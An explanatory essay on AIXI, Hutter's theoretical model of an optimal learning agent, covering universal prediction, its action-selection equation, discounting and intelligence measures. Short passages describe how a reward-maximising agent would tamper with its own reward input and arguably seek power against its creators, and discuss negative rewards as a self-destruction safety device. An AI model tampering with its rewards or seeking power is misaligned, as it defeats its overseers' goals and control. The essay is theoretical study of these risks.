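# AIXI as the limit of intelligence, and what it cannot predict about real systems

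## What problem was AIXI built to solve?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, learns about them as it acts, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. It is a definition, not software, because no program can carry out the full calculation that defines it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter built it by combining two older theories, one of decision and one of prediction. So far it has served mainly as a standard of comparison. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls it "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior".

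Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, described the theory of prediction that AIXI uses at a Caltech conference in 1960 and published it in two papers in 1964, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*. Hutter introduced AIXI in a paper in 2000 and published a book on it in 2005, according to the online notice *New intro textbook on AIXI*. His student Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote a more readable account in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). The 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt covers the same material at greater length and adds two decades of later results.

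### The agent and its environment

In the model, an agent and an environment take turns. At each step the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back a percept, made up of an observation (ordinary information) and a reward (a number). The agent's task is to maximize its total reward over time.

Legg illustrates this with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player calls whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. The player wins both coins if the call is right and nothing if it is wrong, and the game repeats. The player is the agent, and the coins together with whoever pays out are the environment. The call is the action, the coins as they lie are the observation, and the dollar (or its absence) is the reward. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far, such as "called 1, saw one head, won a dollar; called 1, saw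 two heads, won nothing". A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history that could arise, such as "always call 1" or "call 1 for twenty rounds, then call whichever number has come up most often".

Formally, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept, given the history and the latest action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, usually assume that what happens next depends only on the present state. Legg and Hutter drop that assumption and let it depend on anything in the history. They want the model to cover chess, flying an aeroplane and writing a novel as well as coins, and in most of these cases events from long ago can still matter.

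### Known and unknown environments

Suppose the player knows that both coins are fair. One head comes up in half of the rounds, no heads in a quarter and two heads in a quarter, so the best policy is to call 1 every time, which earns an average of 50 cents a round. If the player knows instead that each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of rounds, so the best call is 2. Neither case requires any learning. The player can use decision theory, working out the expected reward of every policy and choosing the policy with the highest.

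The recipe also applies, in principle, to hard games. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of chess, where an exhaustive search from the opening position would find perfect play, though no computer could finish it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, says that assuming an environment is fully known and free of chance "has trivialized everything".

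A player who does not know the bias of the coins also needs an initial opinion about them before the first toss and a way to update it from the rounds seen so far. A list of possible biases is not enough, because the coins might follow a pattern, or the person tossing them might swap them after a run of wins. Catt compares the general case to playing an unfamiliar video game, where the player must discover the rules while already being scored.

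Hutter argues that computing power alone would not remove this difficulty. Unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody has stated precisely what those problems are. He therefore offers AIXI primarily as a statement of the problem, defining what it would mean to act as well as possible in an environment one knows almost nothing about.

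Bayes' rule had long provided part of the answer. It takes a set of hypotheses, each with a starting weight (its prior), multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the data, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rule does not settle which hypotheses to include or what their priors should be. Equal priors are not a neutral choice, because they depend on how one groups the possibilities. Legg points out that "fair" gets a prior of one third if the options for a coin are "biased to heads", "biased to tails" and "fair", but one half if they are just "biased" and "fair". Equal positive priors also cannot sum to one over an infinite list of hypotheses.

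### Solomonoff's answer for prediction

Solomonoff asked only how to predict the next symbol in a sequence, not how to choose actions. He proposed treating every computer program as a hypothesis about the sequence's source, with a prior determined by the program's length.

This needs a precise notion of a program. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program, including programs that imitate other Turing machines; an ordinary computer would qualify if it had infinite memory and never broke down. Now feed such a machine random bits, one coin flip at a time. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of *n* bits is 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves it. Solomonoff took the prior probability that a sequence begins with the string *x* to be the chance that the machine, fed in this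 way, produces output beginning with *x*:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum leaves out any program that is just a shorter program with unused bits added at the end. These weights, which halve with each additional bit of program length, are the universal prior.

This weighting of programs follows two old maxims. Epicurus held that one should keep every explanation consistent with the facts, so no program starts with a weight of zero. William of Occam held that one should prefer the simpler explanation, so shorter programs start with more weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the second maxim from indifference between strings. A 10-bit program forms the opening of 2⁹⁰ of the possible 100-bit strings, and a 20-bit program forms the opening of only 2⁸⁰. If all these strings are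 equally likely, the shorter program gets 1,024 times the weight, without any assumed preference for simplicity. But the strings are in one particular machine's language, so the result depends partly on the choice of machine.

As a small example of the method, suppose only four programs exist, with the lengths given below, and the sequence turns out to be 0, 1, 0, 0. Each entry is one program's share of the total weight.

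| Program prints | Length | Prior weight | Share at start | After 0 | After 0, 1 | After 0, 1, 0 | After 0, 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for ever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 8/21 | 8/13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for ever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 8/21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 repeated | 4 bits | 1/16 | 4/21 | 4/13 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| 010 repeated | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/21 | 1/13 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |

Each observation eliminates the programs it contradicts, and the weights of the remaining programs are rescaled proportionally to sum to 1. The third bit changes nothing because both remaining programs predicted it. Their weighted prediction then gives a probability of 4/5 that the fourth bit will be 1, but it is 0. This leaves the longest program with all the weight, which is possible only because its initial weight was above zero.

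If all programs were included, no program's share would ever reach exactly 1. There are always other programs that match the data so far but break the pattern later, such as one that prints 010 a thousand times and then switches to 1s. These programs start with less weight because specifying the switch takes extra bits.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of machine

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity, since a one-line loop prints them. A thousand random digits have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. For a source μ that involves chance, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies its probabilities. A fair coin is a very simple source, even though nearly every long record of its tosses is complex. No general method can compute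 K, because a short program may run for so long that nobody can tell whether it will ever produce the object.

Complexity also depends on the machine that runs the programs. The invariance theorem limits how much. Suppose that machine B can run an interpreter for machine A's programs, and that the interpreter is *c* bits long. Any program for A then works on B with the interpreter placed in front, so

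K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c,

and the same holds the other way round with another constant. The constant depends on the two machines and not on the object. If the interpreter takes 2,000 bits, that is trifling for an object of a million bits and overwhelming for one of fifty.

So the theorem is weaker than it sounds. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that any string, however complex, has complexity 1 on some universal machine, because a machine can be designed with that string built in. They exclude such machines by assuming a "natural" one, meaning roughly one with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. But they concede that no reference machine has been agreed on, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. A poor choice of machine adds only a limited amount of error to a predictor, as the error bound below implies, but it can do much more harm to an agent that acts.

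### How large the errors can be

Solomonoff proved his central result in 1978. Let μ be the true source of a binary sequence, which may be any computable probability distribution. Let S_t be the expected squared difference between two probabilities for the *t*-th bit being 0: the one that the universal predictor gives and the true one. In Legg's statement of the theorem,

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

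The sum runs over an infinite sequence, and yet it is finite. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits it is at most about 347. The predictor's probability can therefore be off by 0.5 or more on no more than about 1,400 occasions on average, and by 0.1 or more on about 34,700, however long the sequence goes on. Moving to a machine that needs a 2,000-bit interpreter raises the limit by at most 693. (Rathmanner and Hutter give the bound as K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, roughly double, since they add up the errors for both symbols.)

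The table shows why such a limit exists. The product of the probabilities that the mixture of four programs gave to the bits that actually came is 13/21 × 5/13 × 1 × 1/5 = 1/21, which is exactly the correct program's initial share. A weighted mixture always gives the data at least the probability that the true hypothesis gives them, multiplied by that hypothesis's prior weight. The sum of the squared errors is at most half the negative logarithm of the product. Here the sum is 1.16 and the limit is ½ ln 21, or 1.52. In the full theory the prior weight is 2^(−K(μ)), and its logarithm produces the K(μ) in the theorem.

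The theorem doesn't determine when the errors will occur. A source may produce a simple sequence for a million steps and then a complicated one, and the program for it must include the change. But the data already seen does help to limit later errors. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a source that endlessly repeats one picture with a complexity of about a million bits. At the start, the limit on total error is in the hundreds of thousands. After the picture has appeared once, the shortest description of the source *given the data* is little more than "copy that again", and the limit on the remaining errors drops to a small constant.

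These results are for the exact predictor, which nobody can build. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study what still holds for an approximate one. They measure the approximation error by η, the predictor's extra prediction loss, in bits, on data drawn from the universal mixture. The predictor's total squared error on a source μ is then at most on the order of K(μ) + η · 2^(K(μ)). If K(μ) is 30 bits and η is 0.001 bits, the second term is about a million, while the exact predictor's total squared error is at most about 10.

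They also prove that for infinitely many sources, some approximation does this badly. The construction picks an opening to which the mixture assigns very low probability and replaces the predictions after it with coin flips. This adds almost no error on average, but if a source always begins with that opening, everything after it is predicted by coin flips. Averaged over sources by their prior weights, the extra error is only of the order of η. The bad case concerns the worst predictor within a given shortfall, and a typical trained network may do far better. Still, a predictor that is close to the ideal on average may be far from it in a particular rare environment.

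Solomonoff's theory covers prediction by an observer who cannot affect what happens, such as someone forecasting the positions of the planets. A chess player's moves, by contrast, change what comes next. To handle such cases, Hutter took the decision-theoretic rule for acting in a known environment and replaced the true environment with a universal mixture of all computable environments, each of which responds to the agent's actions with percepts. Solomonoff's guarantee of fast convergence does not automatically carry over to the resulting agent, AIXI, because an agent sees only what follows from the action it took, while a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed. Legg reports that comparably fast convergence is impossible for AIXI in some settings and an open question in others.

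## How does AIXI choose what to do?

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define AIXI as the optimal policy in the universal mixture of environments. AIXI is therefore Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, though another may well do better in the agent's actual environment.

### The equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent as one equation. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the actions, e₁, e₂ and so on the percepts, and r₁, r₂ and so on the rewards they contain. The current step is k, and the agent's life ends after step m. Split into two lines for legibility, the equation is

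aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−length of q), summed over all programs q that output e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ.

"Arg max" means the action that gives the maximum. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, starting with the second line.

Each program q is one possible environment, which takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. It counts towards the sum only if its output matches every percept so far and the particular future being considered. Its weight is the one it has in Solomonoff's prior. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that the history contradicts. It does not need to rescale the remaining weights, because dividing all the totals by the same number does not change which is largest.

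The programs are deterministic, but the mixture also covers environments that involve chance. For example, a program can have the results of *n* coin tosses written into it. This makes it about *n* bits longer, so it has about 2⁻ⁿ of the weight of a program without them. There are 2ⁿ such programs, one for each possible series of results, and together they behave like a single environment with a fair coin. Each toss eliminates half of the remaining programs.

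In the first line, the formula multiplies the total reward of one possible future by its weight. The innermost sum, over eₘ, averages over the possible last percepts. The innermost maximum then picks the best last action separately for each possible history before it. The next sum and maximum do the same for the step before, and so on back to the outermost maximum, which gives the action to take now.

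This alternation is called expectimax. Hutter compares it to minimax, the method by which chess programs assume that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for them. Expectimax puts a weighted average in place of the worst reply. The tree of possible futures grows quickly: with only two actions and two percepts, ten steps already give 4¹⁰, or about a million, different histories. (The weights are a worse obstacle, since no program can compute them exactly.)

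### Why the agent does not predict its own actions

AIXI's programs take the actions as input and output only the percepts, whereas a program in Solomonoff's theory has to output the whole sequence. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes the agent and the environment as two machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes an action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, and neither machine can read the other's working memory. An action also cannot affect earlier percepts, a rule that *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) calls the chronological condition.

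The maximum in the equation compares possible actions, most of which the agent will never take. This requires a prediction of what would follow from each action, which a program that accepts any action as input can provide.

Predicting the actions as well would also turn the agent's own choices into evidence about the world. Suppose that there are just two possible environments and two actions:

| | Weight | A pays | B pays |
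|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Environment 2 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 |

A model that also predicted actions could link environment 2 with an agent that picks B nine times in ten, and environment 1 with an agent that picks B one time in ten. Given that the agent picks B, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of environment 2 from 1/3 to 9/11. B would then look worth 0.82 and beat A because the agent had treated its own choice as evidence about the environment, although it had learned nothing about what B pays. When the model takes actions as inputs instead of predicting them, environment 2 keeps its weight of 1/3 whichever action the agent considers, and B is worth 0.33.

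AIXI therefore has hypotheses about everything except itself. In particular, it cannot represent the machine that runs it as something its environment might damage.

### Exploration without a bonus for novelty

In the two-environment example, A is clearly the better choice if there is only one step, since 0.5 is more than 0.33. With more steps, the agent can try B once and then act on the result. If B pays 1, the agent is in environment 2 and should stay with B, for a total of m. If B pays 0, it is in environment 1 and should choose A for the remaining m − 1 steps, for a total of (m − 1)/2. The expected total is

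(1/3) · m + (2/3) · (m − 1)/2 = (2m − 1)/3,

against m/2 for always choosing A.

| Steps (m) | Always A | Try B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.33 |
| 100 | 50 | 66.33 |

The two plans tie at two steps. With more than two, the agent explores, and it tries B at the first step because each step of delay gives up part of the possible gain.

The gain from exploring comes entirely from the order of the sums and maxima, which lets later actions depend on earlier percepts. If the agent had to fix all its actions in advance, each B would have an expected reward of 0.33 and each A 0.5, so it would never choose B, however long it had. An agent told at the start which environment it was in would expect a total reward of 2m/3, which is one third of a unit more than this agent expects for any m above 1.

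Practical learning programs often need a separate incentive to explore, such as extra reward for seeing something new, but AIXI has none. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out that it explores only where the information is likely to be useful, and stops once it is sufficiently certain. Suppose a third action, C, gives a reward of 0.4 in both environments and shows a new random picture every time. An agent with a large enough bonus for novelty would choose C forever. AIXI would never choose it, because A gives more reward and the pictures reveal nothing about B.

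Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts from experience how much reward will follow each action, without simulating an environment or planning as AIXI does. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a fixed probability it picks an action at random. If that probability is 10 per cent, AIQI will keep choosing B on about 5 per cent of steps in environment 1, long after it has learned that B gives no reward, whereas AIXI tries B only once.

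But AIXI may also never explore. If environment 2 has weight w instead of 1/3, trying B is worthwhile only when m is greater than 1/w − 1. With a weight of 1/1000, m must be more than 999 steps, so an agent with 500 steps left would always choose A and never find out whether B gives twice the reward.

### How far ahead to look

So the same agent with the same beliefs can act differently depending on its lifetime m. In his 2012 account, Hutter lists m, the sets of possible actions and percepts, and the universal machine among the things somebody must fix before the equation gives an answer, although he has described AIXI as free of adjustable parameters. Genewein and colleagues note that tasks without a fixed end have no single correct way to weigh early rewards against late ones.

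Letting m be infinite would avoid the choice, but total reward may then be infinite for many policies, which leaves no way to rank them. Even when total reward is finite, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment that amounts to a button that gives a reward only once. If the agent first presses it at step t, the reward is 1 − 1/t, so pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Pressing one step later always gives more, but never pressing gives nothing.

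An agent with a known lifetime presses at the last step. If its horizon moves with it, so that it always plans ten steps ahead, the best moment to press is always the last of the ten, and the agent never presses. According to *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, a horizon that grows with the square of the current step can also lead to very poor policies.

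The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies the reward at each step by a weight. The weights shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Under geometric discounting, each weight is γ times the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the best time to press the button is step 4. In the two-environment example, trying B first is worthwhile if γ is above 0.5.

Discounting also gives the agent a horizon, though a less visible one. Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, describes the "effective horizon" as how far ahead the agent can plan while still accounting for a chosen share of the available return. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula for geometric discounting. If the share is 95 per cent, the effective horizon is 29 steps for γ = 0.9 and 299 for γ = 0.99. Leike also treats a finite lifetime as a special case of discounting, in which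 rewards after step m have zero weight. For every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* observes.

The weights need not shrink geometrically. If the weight of step k is 1/k², then at step k about half the remaining weight lies in the next k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports experiments with this kind of discounting, in which the growing horizon affected when an agent chose to collect distant rewards.

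In all these schemes the weight of a reward depends on the step at which it arrives, not on the agent's current step, so the agent does not change its mind merely because time has passed. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight depends on how far off the reward is, lacks this property. Suppose a reward *d* steps away has weight 1/(1 + d), and the agent plans ten steps ahead. Staying put gives a reward of 4 per step. Setting out gives nothing for four steps and then a single reward of 100. Setting out now is worth 100/5 = 20, while staying for one step and then setting out is worth 4 + 100/6, or about 20.7, more than any other plan. The agent therefore stays, planning to leave at the next step, but then it faces the same choice and stays again.

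The 2017 experiments produced this kind of procrastination in a working program. The program implemented an agent that knows its environment, so it procrastinated because of how it valued time rather than because of mistaken beliefs.

### Reward and other goals

The reward also comes from outside, and nothing in the equation determines what it should measure. For chess it might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. For a hypothetical humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain, Hutter suggests a mixture of its battery level, the condition of its body and marks from a teacher. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he explains that the reward arrives as part of the percept because people will eventually be the environment, and they want to decide what counts as good.

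AIXI maximises a number that it receives, so given the chance, it would tamper with its own input to receive high numbers instead of bringing about whatever the numbers were meant to track. Mennen (2012) raised this weakness in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* as a reason for changing the model. Wyeth and Hutter add that such an agent would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Wyeth and Hutter would like a version of AIXI whose goals somebody can specify directly.

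Their version replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history as a whole. Percepts can then consist of observations alone. Ordinary discounted reward is one such function. Another could score a history by how much the agent learned from it, as in Laurent Orseau's earlier "knowledge-seeking agents", which explore because they are built to seek surprise.

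Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough opening of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. They show that an optimal policy always exists under this condition. The utility function in the undiscounted button example is not continuous, because however long the agent has gone without pressing, its final utility could still be 0 or almost 1.

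The new agent is more general, but it only partly answers Mennen's objection, because a history contains only what the agent did and perceived. If the utility function gives a high score to observations of a healthy patient, a convincing fake image scores as high as a real recovery.

### When the probabilities do not add up to one

Assigning a utility to whole histories requires deciding what a history is worth if it ends, a question that the reward equation had hidden. Some programs in the mixture do produce histories that end. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains that a program on a universal machine may produce an endless sequence or a finite one. For example, a program might output three percepts and then compute forever without producing a fourth. It has positive weight as long as its three percepts match the history, but it assigns zero probability to every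 possible fourth percept.

Suppose that after some action, programs with half of the remaining weight predict one percept, programs with a quarter predict another, and programs with the last quarter stall without producing anything. The probabilities of the next percept then add up to only 3/4. Nobody can remove all the stalling programs beforehand, because no algorithm can identify them in general.

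Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the starting weights of the environments may also sum to less than one. This alone is harmless, because multiplying all the weights by the same factor changes no decision. A shortfall that arises as AIXI interacts with its environment can affect decisions, because it can be larger after one action than after another.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Death here means that no more percepts arrive. A policy chooses an action in response to a history that ends in a percept, so without a percept there is no next action. They prove that for an agent maximising expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0.

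That hidden zero has odd effects. Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment offers two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with no risk of ending the interaction. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 then has an expected value of 1, and always choosing action 2 has an expected value of 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1.

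Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes action 1 pay −2 and action 2 pay −1. If nothing could end the interaction, this would lower the value of every policy by exactly 3 and change no decision. But in this example the agent can die, and always choosing action 1 is now worth −2 while always choosing action 2 is worth −1/3. The agent now prefers the dangerous action because death still counts as 0, which is higher than either reward.

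Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, the agent avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, the agent chooses certain death whenever an action leads to it. They tentatively suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety device, because an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so before it became dangerous. They also acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a hazard.

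An agent that has to learn about its environment also has trouble estimating its risk of death, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that differ only in that one includes a 10 per cent chance of death at every step. Each step it survives multiplies the weight of the risky hypothesis by 0.9 relative to the safe one. After 50 steps, the risky hypothesis has a probability of about half a per cent, even if it is true. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the course it actually follows. The estimate may stay high for actions it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, because it has gathered no evidence that they are safe.

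All this depends on reading the missing probability as death, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for doing so. In a post about the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth says that the reading lacks sufficient justification. A program that stalls may just have failed as a predictor. Their alternative is to read the missing probability as ignorance, so that it could belong to any continuation. The mixture then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing probability. They value a policy by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value.

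If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings give the same values, because the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros. Standard AIXI, with rewards between 0 and 1, therefore fits either reading. In the perilous environment the values differ, because the lowest possible reward is 1 and the worst continuation after a break gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, which is more than the safe action is worth.

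The pessimistic rule also removes the reversal that Martin and colleagues found. Subtracting 3 from every reward lowers the value of every continuation by 3, including the worst, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An agent with only negative rewards no longer has a reason to seek an end to its percepts, so the proposed safety device would not work on it.

Wyeth and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter. The missing probability can be treated as ignorance without assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute it. The most common proposal, Solomonoff's, is roughly to ignore the programs that have stopped and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If designers want AIXI to allow for death, they can represent it explicitly as a percept that repeats forever and choose that percept's reward.

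## In what sense is AIXI the limit of intelligence?

Researchers who call AIXI the limit of intelligence can mean three things. AIXI may have the highest possible score on some measure of intelligence. AIXI's behaviour may be what a learning agent approaches as its experience grows without end, or what a running program approaches as its computing power grows without end. Some of these claims are better supported than others, and the first depends on how one measures intelligence.

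### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that phrase into a formula. The Legg–Hutter score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, as in the universal prior.

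Legg and Hutter represented goals as rewards. To avoid a separate measure of intelligence for every discount rate, they included only environments whose rewards total at most 1. They took "a wide range" to mean every computable environment, which probably includes our own, since they knew of no physical law that a computer could not simulate. An infinite collection cannot have equal weights, so they gave simpler environments more weight. They argued that intelligence tests already do something similar. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58.

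The weight depends on how complex an environment is, which is different from how difficult it is. An environment could have elaborate rules and still give the full reward whatever the agent did.

Legg and Hutter checked the formula against a few simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because nearly every environment has some regularity to exploit. An agent that looks two steps ahead scores higher still. In their playground example, climbing a slide gives no reward, but the ride down gives sixteen times the reward for resting at that step. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores below the agent with the table, because chess is a single environment with a small weight.

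An agent's score under the formula doesn't depend on how it produces its behaviour. A machine that looked up every answer in a table would score as high as one that worked out the same answers. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care about how well a system performs.

### A maximum by construction

The proof that AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score is short. A policy's expected reward in a mixture of environments is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in each environment. The policy's Legg–Hutter score is therefore its expected reward in the universal mixture, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximizes this expected reward.

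The earlier example with two environments shows the arithmetic. Action A pays 0.5 in both, while B pays nothing in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. Over ten steps the totals are:

| Policy | Environment 1 (weight 2/3) | Environment 2 (weight 1/3) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always B | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Try B once, then keep the better action | 4.5 | 10 | 6.33 |

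The identity is exact only if the agent and the score use the same environments, weights and way of counting reward. Legg and Hutter's original score has no explicit discounting and covers a narrower class of environments than some later versions of AIXI, so their definitions have to be made to match first.

AIXI gets the top score mostly because of how the score was defined. Legg and Hutter say they derived it from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. Leike calls the result "not surprising" for the same reason in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The case for AIXI as the most intelligent agent therefore depends on the arguments for the score, which are that it follows from ordinary definitions of intelligence and ranks simple agents sensibly. The proof gives someone who rejects the score no independent reason to rank AIXI first.

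Leike proves that if rewards are scaled so that each environment's total lies between 0 and 1, no policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because one computable environment always gives a total of 1 and another always gives 0. Leike also proves that a version of AIXI that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score, and that this score is as hard to reach as the highest. No computable policy reaches either score, but computable policies can get arbitrarily close to both.

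They can do so by memorising a finite table of AIXI's actions for every history up to some step, chosen so late that the remaining rewards hardly count. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.99, a table covering 299 steps brings the score within 0.05 of AIXI's. Even with only two possible percepts, the table would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. After step 299 the agent could repeat a single action for ever and still score within 0.05 of AIXI, so a score near the maximum does not rule out very stupid behaviour at later steps.

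### What the guarantees mean in one environment

An agent acts in one environment, where a Bayes-optimal policy can do worse than a cruder one. If environment 1 in the table is the real one, always choosing A earns 5 and the Bayes-optimal policy earns 4.5.

Legg and Hutter regard this as the right result. In their example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player soon learns that "yes" wins the note, but doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. An intelligent player says "yes" and dies, while a less intelligent one who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter want to measure whether an agent does what is most likely to succeed given what it knows, even if that sometimes ends badly.

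*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concludes that agents that start with substantial knowledge about Earth do better on Earth than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI. Genewein and colleagues answer that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison would give it the same training data as its rival. They concede that even then a more specialised system may do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is sure to do better only as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks.

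Hutter also proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted sum than AIXI, which is impossible because AIXI maximizes that sum. In the table, "always B" fails this test because trying B once does better in environment 1 and equally well in environment 2. "Always A" passes despite its lower score because no policy beats it in environment 1.

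Pareto optimality does not guarantee that AIXI does well in the actual environment, where another policy may do better. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, so the criterion cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones.

Hutter's stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, means that a rival's weighted gains over AIXI in some environments cannot exceed its weighted losses in others. Leike shows that this is equivalent to having the highest Legg–Hutter score.

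The guarantee does limit how far a rival can outperform AIXI in a single environment. If the rival does worse than AIXI in only one environment, its gain in another is at most that loss multiplied by the ratio of the losing environment's weight to the gaining environment's weight. "Always A" loses 5 in environment 2, so it could gain at most 2.5 in environment 1, and it actually gains 0.5. Under the universal prior, the permitted gain doubles with each bit by which the environment where the rival gains is more complex than the one where it loses. With a difference of ten bits, a loss of 0.0005 allows a gain of 0.5. The guarantee therefore still allows a specialist to outperform AIXI by a wide margin in a complex environment.

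### As experience grows

A poor start would matter less if AIXI always caught up in the end. Its predictions do become accurate in any computable environment, with a small total error, much like those of Solomonoff's predictor. But Leike and Hutter point out that this result covers only the actions AIXI takes. For example, the earlier agent with 500 steps left never tries B and correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 at each step. If environment 2 is the real one, it collects half the reward it could have.

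Hutter's self-optimising theorem is about reward rather than prediction. A policy is self-optimising on a class of environments if, in every one of them, its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. The theorem says that if some policy is self-optimising on a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is too.

To see why, let an agent's shortfall be the reward it misses by not knowing its environment. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest weighted average shortfall of any policy, so its average is at most the rival's. Its shortfall in the true environment, times that environment's weight, is at most its own weighted average. Therefore, if the rival's average reward approaches the optimum in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy's must too.

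The argument gives a weak bound on speed. If the rival's shortfall never exceeds some amount, the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in the true environment is at most that amount divided by the environment's weight. For an environment with a complexity of 30 bits, the bound is about a billion times that amount. The actual shortfall may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

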